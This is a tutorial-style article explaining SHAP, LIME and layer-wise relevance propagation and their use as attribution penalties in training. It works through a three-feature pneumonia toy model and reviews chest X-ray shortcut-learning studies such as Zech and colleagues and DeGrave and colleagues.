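# SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation as explanations and as training constraints

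## What is a feature attribution, and why put one in a training loss?

SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Given a model and one input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, each method assigns every part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. LRP dates from 2015, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) from 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) from 2017. People usually use these methods to inspect a model after training. Since 2017, some researchers have also used such numbers during training, penalising the model when a part of the input that shouldn't matter receives a large number.

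Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a score. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel or a patient's age. A classifier returns one raw score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the class it scores is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 therefore means 50%, and a logit of 1.5 means about 82%.

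The function also contains adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets. A loss measures how wrong the model is on the training examples. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

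One can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the output with respect to the features. The result is the input gradient, which has one derivative per feature and measures how fast the output would change if that feature moved a little. This derivative can be zero even when the feature has affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the input gradient is therefore 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

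An attribution therefore needs something to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction f(x), relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". They argue that people assign blame in this way too, by asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. They suggest choosing a baseline for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for photographs. A different baseline will usually produce different attributions. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives a looser definition that mentions only the model and the input. Neither definition specifies how to compute aᵢ, and SHAP, LIME and LRP each do it differently.

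SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation each explain one prediction at a time. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call such explanations local and contrast them with global ones, which describe the logic of the whole model. Averaging a thousand local attributions does not quite give a global explanation, because the average describes the model's behaviour only at those thousand inputs. Schwalbe and Finzel also distinguish explaining a model from correcting it, which can be done by constraining the learning process. Putting an attribution in the training loss changes the weights, and therefore the model being explained, whereas computing it after training leaves the weights unchanged.

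### Which methods need the network's layers

LIME and the sampling form of SHAP only require running the model on selected inputs and recording the outputs. They are therefore called model-agnostic, meaning that the model could be a neural network, a decision tree or a service on somebody else's server. SHAP is a family of methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes KernelSHAP, which samples subsets of the features, as the model-agnostic member, and notes that versions for specific types of model also exist.

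LRP is not model-agnostic, because it needs the weights of every layer and the intermediate values that the network computed on the way to its output. It starts from a chosen logit and passes that score backward, layer by layer, to the features. The resulting numbers are called relevance. Writers sometimes call LRP "model-agnostic" in another sense. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, use the term for an implementation of LRP whose code doesn't have to be rewritten for each new architecture. That implementation applies to ReLU-based networks and still uses their weights and intermediate values.

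Two networks can return the same output for every input and yet have different weights. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP may give two such networks different attributions. LIME and KernelSHAP give both networks the same attributions, apart from sampling noise, because they use only the networks' outputs.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 thesis, warns that methods which only query a model may pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the model's inner workings. These methods are convenient because they don't need the model's weights, but this matters less in training, since whoever trains a network already has the weights.

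### Shortcuts: the chest X-ray case

Researchers put feature attributions in the training loss because models learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because gradient descent gives weight to features that lower the loss.

The example that papers in this area cite most readily is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a neural network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together and measured its AUC, the probability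 that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without (0.5 for guessing). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Part of the network's score of 0.931 had little to do with lungs. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same test. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

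Zech and colleagues then varied the imbalance in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the experiment is good evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

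The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Heatmaps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. Later papers tend to simplify this finding. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes systems that exploited hospital tags to diagnose pneumonia. The original evidence is less direct, because the token showed up in heatmaps of the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia.

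Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) directly tested whether COVID-19 classifiers use markings on X-rays, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained models the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The models lost half of their predictive performance on data from elsewhere. The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative images. Markers typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, markers typical of negative images lowered them, and the effect was larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size, which is strong evidence that the models used the markers.

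Some shortcuts are harder to locate. Zech and colleagues' hospital-identifying network could identify the source of an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from most of its regions individually, so painting over the token would have left plenty of other clues. The team also found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. They learned why only by looking at the images themselves. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours.

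Newer models still have this problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains as treatment, so a patient who has just arrived with a collapsed lung will not have one. The researchers advise caution because some of their drain labels turned out to be wrong.

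### From reading attributions to training on them

Attributions work less well than one would hope in their obvious use here, which is to let a doctor notice when the model depends on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two X-ray classifiers at one hospital and tested them there and at two external sites. For each prediction, they measured how strongly the attribution concentrated on the chest and tested whether this measure helped to detect wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, adding the measure to the model's own confidence never raised the AUC for error detection by more than 0.011. On smaller samples, LIME and SHAP were close to chance at the training hospital and inconsistent elsewhere. Even if a map did expose a shortcut, somebody would still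 have to repair the model.

Hence the attribution penalty, which turns the complaint about the explanation into a second term of the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss is the ordinary one, such as cross-entropy. For the explanation loss, somebody first marks the features of each training example that should not matter. The marking is a mask m, with mᵢ = 1 if feature i is irrelevant and mᵢ = 0 if the model may use it. In the general form that Heo and colleagues give, the explanation loss is then

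Σ (mᵢ · aᵢ)²

over all features i and all training examples. Attributions of permitted features drop out, because their mask is 0. Those of forbidden features enter squared, so a large negative attribution costs as much as a large positive one. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. At λ = 0 training is ordinary training, and at a very large λ the model gives up accuracy in order to keep the forbidden attributions near zero.

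Notation varies between papers. Bassi and colleagues set the mask to 1 where the image is relevant and 0 in the background, the reverse of the convention here. They also weight the two loss terms by 1 − P and P, which for a fixed P is equivalent to λ = P/(1 − P) up to an overall factor.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the input gradient as the attribution in *Right for the Right Reasons* and labelled the two loss terms "right answers" and "right reasons". They consider a model right for the right reasons if its implicit rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. They hope that constraining a model's explanations will also change its behaviour, provided the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully.

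The loss contains the attribution and nothing else about how the model uses the feature. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty through any change of weights that makes the attribution small, including changes that leave the shortcut in place. For example, the one-variable function from earlier has an input gradient of 0 at x = 2, so a penalty on the input gradient at that point is zero even though the output still depends on x. Heo and colleagues raise the related worry that the penalty acts on the attributions of the training examples, and small attributions there need not mean that the model ignores the shortcut across the rest of the input space.

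### A model small enough to check by hand

Three features are enough to compare the methods on a single prediction:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ½·x₃

Here f is the logit for pneumonia, x₁ and x₂ are two signs in the lungs, and x₃ is the metal marker. Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The marker is the shortcut. It was correlated with pneumonia in the training data, so training gave it a weight of ½. As a network, the model has one hidden ReLU unit, which receives x₁ and x₂ with weight 1 each and has a bias of −1, while x₃ connects directly to the output.

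When both lung signs are present, the ReLU's input is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and it outputs 1. Its input is 0 with only one sign and −1 with neither, so it outputs 0 in both cases. The lung signs therefore contribute only when both are present, while the marker adds ½ regardless of the lung signs.

The prediction to explain is at x = (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1 + ½ = 1.5. The reference input is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. The mask is (0, 0, 1), which reduces the explanation loss to a₃². The person training the model wants the weight on x₃ to fall from ½ to 0, so that the output at (1, 1, 1) is 1 with or without the marker. The loss penalizes only the size of a₃, and whether reducing a₃ also reduces the weight depends on how the chosen method computes a₃.

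## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME finds a₃ by making many altered copies of the input, running the model on each, and fitting a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the parts of the input that each copy keeps. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), on the premise that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one input.

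### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into components that a person can understand, because the features a model receives (such as the numbers that encode a word) often mean nothing to people. For text, each word is a component. For images, a segmentation algorithm groups adjoining, similar pixels into components called superpixels. Each component can be on or off. Switching a word off deletes it, and switching a superpixel off paints it grey.

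For tables, the standard implementation cuts each numerical column into four bins that each hold a quarter of the data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this implementation in detail. A column is on if the copy's value lies in the same bin as the original value, and off otherwise. "Off" for a patient's age therefore only means some age from one of the other three bins, whereas a grey image is a definite reference input.

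LIME then makes copies of the input with randomly chosen components switched off. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw how many components to keep and then which ones. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, describes a version that switches each superpixel on or off independently. Either way, a list z of ones and zeros records which components are on, and x_z is the corresponding copy. The model returns f(x_z), which Ribeiro and colleagues take to be the probability of the class they want to explain.

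Copies close to the original count for more. Each gets the weight

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original. This weighting function is the kernel, and σ is its width. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly with distance.

The last step fits the simple formula, or surrogate, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, by choosing the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

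over all copies. The first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near the input. The second, Ω, measures how complicated the surrogate is. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if at most K coefficients differ from zero and to infinity otherwise, so the explanation never lists more than K components. Finding the best K exactly is too slow. They therefore select K components with the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit those K by weighted least squares.

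The running time depends mostly on how long the model takes to process the copies. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for one by Google's Inception image network. Hardware has improved since 2016, but running the model thousands of times per explanation is still a serious burden for anyone who wants to explain every training example at every training step.

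### LIME on the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model has three on/off features, so there are only eight possible copies, and LIME can use each once without random sampling. If D is the Euclidean distance between on/off lists, D² equals the number k of features switched off. The weight is then aᵏ, with a = exp(−1/σ²). The value of a is close to 1 for a wide kernel and close to 0 for a narrow one. The table lists the copies with their weights for a = ½.

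| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Output | Features off | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | ½ |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | ¼ |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | ¼ |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | ¼ |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | ⅛ |

With these weights and no limit on the number of coefficients, least squares sets each feature's coefficient to the weighted average change in the output when that feature is switched on. Switching on the marker always adds ½, so its coefficient is ½ for every a. Switching on x₁ adds 1 when x₂ is on and 0 when x₂ is off. Copies with x₂ off have a times the weight of the matching copies with x₂ on, so the coefficient of x₁ is (1 · 1 + a · 0)/(1 + a) = 1/(1 + a). The coefficient of x₂ is the same. The intercept w₀ is −1/(1 + a)².

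| a | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Intercept | Surrogate's output at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | −¼ | 1.25 |
| ½ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ½ | −4/9 | 1.39 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 | 1.5 |

The model, the input and the reference input are the same in every row. At a = 1, a lung sign looks as important as the marker, while at a close to 0 it looks twice as important as the marker. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The wide kernel measures how much a sign adds on average over all combinations of the other features, and the narrow one measures how much the output drops when only that sign is removed from this patient's X-ray. People who set the kernel width choose between these measures, often without knowing it. With the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give for tabular data, a would be about 0.8 for three features, and each lung sign would get a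 coefficient of 0.56. Another weighting turns the coefficients into Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

For this model, a₃ equals the marker's weight, so a penalty on a₃² would push that weight towards zero. A person reading a short explanation could still miss the marker. If K = 2 and a is below 1, the Lasso selects the two lung signs, which have larger coefficients, and drops the marker.

LIME's explanation also depends on whether f is the logit, as here, or the probability, as in the original paper. At a = 1 the three features tie on the logit scale, but on the probability scale the marker gets 0.113 and each lung sign gets 0.107, because the curve that converts logits to probabilities flattens as the logit rises.

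### The husky-and-wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

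The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature, as judged by three independent evaluators, rose from 12 to 25.

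This demonstration was early and influential, but modest. It had no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. Snow is also an easy shortcut to spot because it fills large patches of the picture, and 12 students had suspected it beforehand. Flagging wrong predictions on X-rays, as Chapagai and colleagues tried to do, is much harder.

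Another experiment in the same paper used LIME to help remove shortcuts. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism scored 94% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a separate collection of web pages about religion. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning read LIME explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds. This repair works because each word is a separate feature. An image classifier has no single "snow" feature to delete, which is one reason to penalise attributions instead.

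### What the coefficients converge to

Real inputs have too many components for LIME to try every combination, so it uses a random sample of copies, and its coefficients vary with the sample. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, for linear models and a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. Each coefficient's limit is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so the limit is 0 for a feature that the model ignores.

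However, the factor of proportionality differs between features and can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg took the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and added eight features that it doesn't use. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero but that of x₁ was not. The explanation loss on x₂ would then be zero however heavily the model relied on it, so an attribution penalty would not discourage that reliance.

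*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the theory to the default implementation and to any model whose output is bounded. It shows that the choice of bins can give a feature a coefficient of zero even when the model uses that feature. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the feature's slope times the difference between the average value in the input's own bin and the mean of the averages in the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third bin, so the coefficient is about 3.3 times the slope. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input falls in the middle bin, whose average is 0, and the mean of the other averages is also 0, so the coefficient is 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five, every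 LIME coefficient for a ten-feature linear model came close to zero.

The bins have other side effects. Two patients whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. Two nearly identical patients on either side of a boundary can get quite different explanations. LIME can also assign importance to a feature where the model's output is flat. The default weights depend only on how many columns have left their original bin, so a copy whose values have moved far can still count as a near neighbour. Garreau and von Luxburg produced such artefacts with two features and expect them to be less visible with many.

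Theoretical results are more favorable for the text and image versions. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method averages the input gradient along the path from the reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. These results describe the limit of many copies and don't guarantee that one run with a few thousand copies will come close to that limit.

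### Weaknesses and attempted repairs

*GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients come close to their limit with high probability if the number of copies grows in proportion to d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · exp(4/σ²), where d is the number of components. For 20 components, 2⁴ᵈ alone exceeds 10²⁴, but far fewer copies can be enough. For a linear model with 20 features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that runs with 5,000 copies agreed well with the theoretical values. The bound also depends strongly on the kernel width σ. Halving σ from 1 to ½ raises the last factor from about 55 to about 9 million. A narrow kernel gives most copies almost no weight, so few of them affect the fit. Any regularisation then pulls the coefficients towards zero and keeps them from reaching the limit (1, 1, ½) from the pneumonia model.

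Several variants reduce this noise. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many copies it needs, and BayLIME can combine the copies with prior knowledge about the coefficients. DLIME replaces the random copies with real training examples from the cluster nearest to the input. All of them can make LIME more repeatable, but a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. The eight-copy calculation above has no randomness, and its answer still depends on the kernel width. OptiLIME chooses the width automatically to balance stability against how well the surrogate fits. This is sensible for a user who wants a reliable fit, but it doesn't settle which question the user meant to ask.

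Instability can also mean that explanations change when the input changes slightly. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites experiments in which methods that alter the input, as LIME does, were less consistent under such changes than gradient-based methods. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest bin boundaries as a possible cause, and using more altered copies of the input would not help in that case.

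For images, the explanation depends on the segmentation. A superpixel that contains both the metal marker and part of a shoulder gets a single coefficient for both. DSEG-LIME, a variant by Knab and colleagues, uses a large pretrained segmentation model to find more meaningful segments and lets the user choose between coarse and fine ones. Some shortcuts, however, have no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of superpixels can explain. The inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays are another such shortcut.

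Many of the copies are unlike anything in the real data. LIME for tables draws each column independently, even if two columns always rise and fall together. If the two lung signs in the pneumonia model never occurred separately, half of the eight copies would show impossible patients, and the coefficient 1/(1 + a) would depend partly on the model's output for them. MeLIME tries to avoid this by drawing copies from a model of the data, so its attributions also depend on how good that second model is.

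Recent work often replaces the linear surrogate. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME struggles to find the locally important variables of a model that follows different rules in different regions. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses tree-based surrogates, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which combines sampling closer to the input with a nonlinear surrogate. HF-LIME imitated the explained models significantly better than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested, and its error varied less. A more flexible surrogate should fit better, so this is weaker evidence for a better explanation than it may seem. *ABLE* (2025) instead changes the sampling, building its local model from adversarial pairs, which are nearly identical inputs that the explained model classifies differently.

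QLIME, an older variant listed in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), fits a quadratic surrogate. With a term for x₁ · x₂, it would reproduce all eight outputs of the pneumonia model exactly, and the kernel width would no longer matter. But the coefficient of 1 would belong to the pair of lung signs. An attribution penalty requires a number for each feature, so somebody would have to decide how to divide the coefficient between the two signs.

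Nobody can say with confidence which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found public code for only about half of the techniques they surveyed, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. Papers that included another variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME because their code was available.

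## What do SHAP values measure, and how are they computed?

SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide credit between features that only work together, such as the two lung signs. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns jointly. To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings. Several researchers had already applied the rule this way when Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and argued that LIME and similar methods should aim for the same values.

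### The Shapley value

A coalition S is any subset of the M features. A value function v gives each coalition a number v(S). For now, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and all others take their reference values. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the output when i joins. The Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted average of these changes:

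φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains where the weights come from. Features arrive one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the change in the output when it arrives. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i.

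In the pneumonia model, the first lung sign can arrive after four different coalitions:

| Already present | Output before x₁ | Output after x₁ | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ⅙ |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | ⅙ |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | ⅓ |

So φ₁ = ⅙ + ⅓ = ½, and the same calculation gives φ₂ = ½. The marker raises the output by ½ whenever it is added, so φ₃ = ½. The attributions (½, ½, ½) add up to 1.5, the difference between the output at (1, 1, 1) and the output at the reference input. As with LIME, the marker's attribution equals its weight in the model.

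LIME with its widest kernel gave the same three coefficients. With that kernel, LIME matches the Shapley values whenever features interact at most in pairs. For a model that outputs 1 only if three features are all present, it gives each feature a coefficient of ¼, while each Shapley value is ⅓.

Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the total, v(all features) − v(no features).
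- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each attribution is the sum of the attributions under the two.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. For the pneumonia model, we can derive the SHAP values from these axioms without averaging. Additivity lets us explain ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ½·x₃ separately. In the first part, the marker is a dummy, and the lung signs are symmetric and share a total of 1, so they get ½ each. In the second part, both lung signs are dummies, so the marker gets the full ½.

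Lundberg and Lee use an equivalent set of properties. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency, and their "missingness" requires features that are absent from the input to have zero attribution. "Consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution doesn't fall. LIME violates local accuracy on the pneumonia model, because its surrogate's output is lower than the model's at every kernel width.

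They also asked people recruited online to divide credit in two toy models. In one, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 it adds when included first and the 3 it subtracts when included second. The participants' most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. But the two groups had only 30 and 52 people, and the result mostly shows which ways of dividing credit people find natural.

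### What stands in for a missing feature

A model that expects three numbers can't run on two. The axioms say how to divide v, but somebody has to choose v first. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare the main choices:

- Single reference: missing features take their values from one fixed input, as in the calculation above.
- Interventional: missing features take their values from background examples, usually drawn from the training data, and v(S) is the average output.
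- Conditional: v(S) is the average output over only those examples that agree with the input on every feature in S.

The choice matters most when features are correlated. Suppose the patient's record also contains a hospital code x₄, which the model does not use. The code is 1 for half of all patients, and the metal marker appears on exactly those patients' X-rays. Consider only the marker's term in the model, ½·x₃, for a patient with x₃ = x₄ = 1.

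| Value function | v(nothing) | v(x₃) | v(x₄) | v(both) | φ₃ | φ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Interventional | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Conditional | ¼ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ⅛ | ⅛ |

In the last row, the hospital code gives the same information as the marker. Whichever is added first raises the expected output from ¼ to ½, and adding the other changes nothing. The hospital code therefore gets half the credit, although the model does not use it.

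Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in practice. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients, and the model gave weight to only three of them. Conditional Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero attributions, whereas the single-reference form gave them zero. Rare values cause another problem, because if a patient shares no exact measurement with any other patient, any one measurement identifies that patient. The first feature added then gets the whole attribution, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. A tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but nobody knows how close they should be to count as equal.

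The dummy axiom still holds for v, because x₄ does change v under the conditional form. It fails for the model f, which is what people want explained. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible choices of v make the uniqueness result meaningless. That is slightly overstated, because the result does determine how to divide a given v, but it can't justify choosing one of the three rows over the others.

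Some researchers want a feature like the hospital code to receive credit. Kumar and colleagues cite work that measures a feature's influence by the information it carries. This approach can reveal that a model uses a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot affect the output. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing and colleagues treat the choice as a causal problem and defend the interventional form. They argue that an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets the model's inputs, which does not depend on correlations among the patients.

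Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but approximate these by assuming that the features are independent, which yields interventional values. As Kumar and colleagues point out, KernelSHAP therefore computes a different quantity from the one Lundberg and Lee define.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional form requires modeling how the features depend on one another for every possible coalition. Its results also change when the data include the same fact twice. If the two lung signs occur independently, each in half of all patients, conditional values give each sign ⅜ for the ReLU part of the pneumonia model. If the record lists x₂ twice, the model's predictions stay the same, but x₁ rises to 5/12 and the two copies of x₂ get ⅙ each, or ⅓ together.

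The interventional form avoids this but, like LIME, runs the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as the marker together with the code of a hospital that doesn't use it. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

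The interventional and single-reference forms are clearly better for an attribution penalty because a model can bring the penalty to zero by ignoring the forbidden feature. With the conditional form, ignoring the feature may not be enough. If a lung sign often occurs together with the marker, the marker gets a non-zero attribution even when the model reads only the lung sign, and the penalty would discourage the model from using that sign.

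### Estimating the values from model outputs

An exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2ᴹ coalitions, which is 8 for the pneumonia model but more than a billion for a model with 30 features. With the interventional form, each v(S) also takes one model run per background example.

The most direct shortcut is to sample some of the orders in which features can be added. Each sampled order requires M + 1 evaluations of v and gives one marginal contribution per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the averages of these contributions are unbiased and have variance inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the pneumonia model, a lung sign's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability in each order, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.5 with one order and 0.05 with a hundred. The marker's contribution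 is ½ in every order, so a single order gives its exact value.

KernelSHAP instead fits a linear surrogate to sampled coalitions, as LIME does, but with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved that the surrogate's coefficients are the Shapley values if a coalition of s features has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. LIME's usual kernel gives little weight to copies with most features switched off. The Shapley kernel weights nearly empty coalitions as heavily as nearly full ones. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

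The formula gives an infinite weight for s = 0 and s = M. In practice, software replaces these weights with two constraints: the intercept must equal v(no features), and the coefficients must add up to the total. For the pneumonia model, this fixes the intercept at 0 and the sum at 1.5. The lung signs are symmetric, so both get some number p and the marker gets 1.5 − 2p. The other six coalitions all have weight ⅓, and their squared errors add up to

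2p² + 2(2p − 1)² + 2(1 − p)²

which is smallest at p = ½. The attributions are again (½, ½, ½).

With more features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the coalitions. Each sampled coalition helps estimate all the attributions at once. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments, KernelSHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer model runs than methods that sample feature orders. For years, however, nobody could say how large its error would be with a given number of coalitions.

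In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) proved an accuracy guarantee for Leverage SHAP, a modified version of KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, which favours very small and very large ones. Leverage SHAP first draws a size between 1 and M − 1, where M is the number of features and all sizes are equally likely, and then draws a random coalition of that size. Each coalition's chance of being drawn is therefore proportional to its leverage score, which measures how much a data point matters to a regression. The number of coalitions needed for a fixed accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features, roughly as M · log M. The bound on the error in the attributions is looser when a linear surrogate fits the model badly. Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP itself in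 2025.

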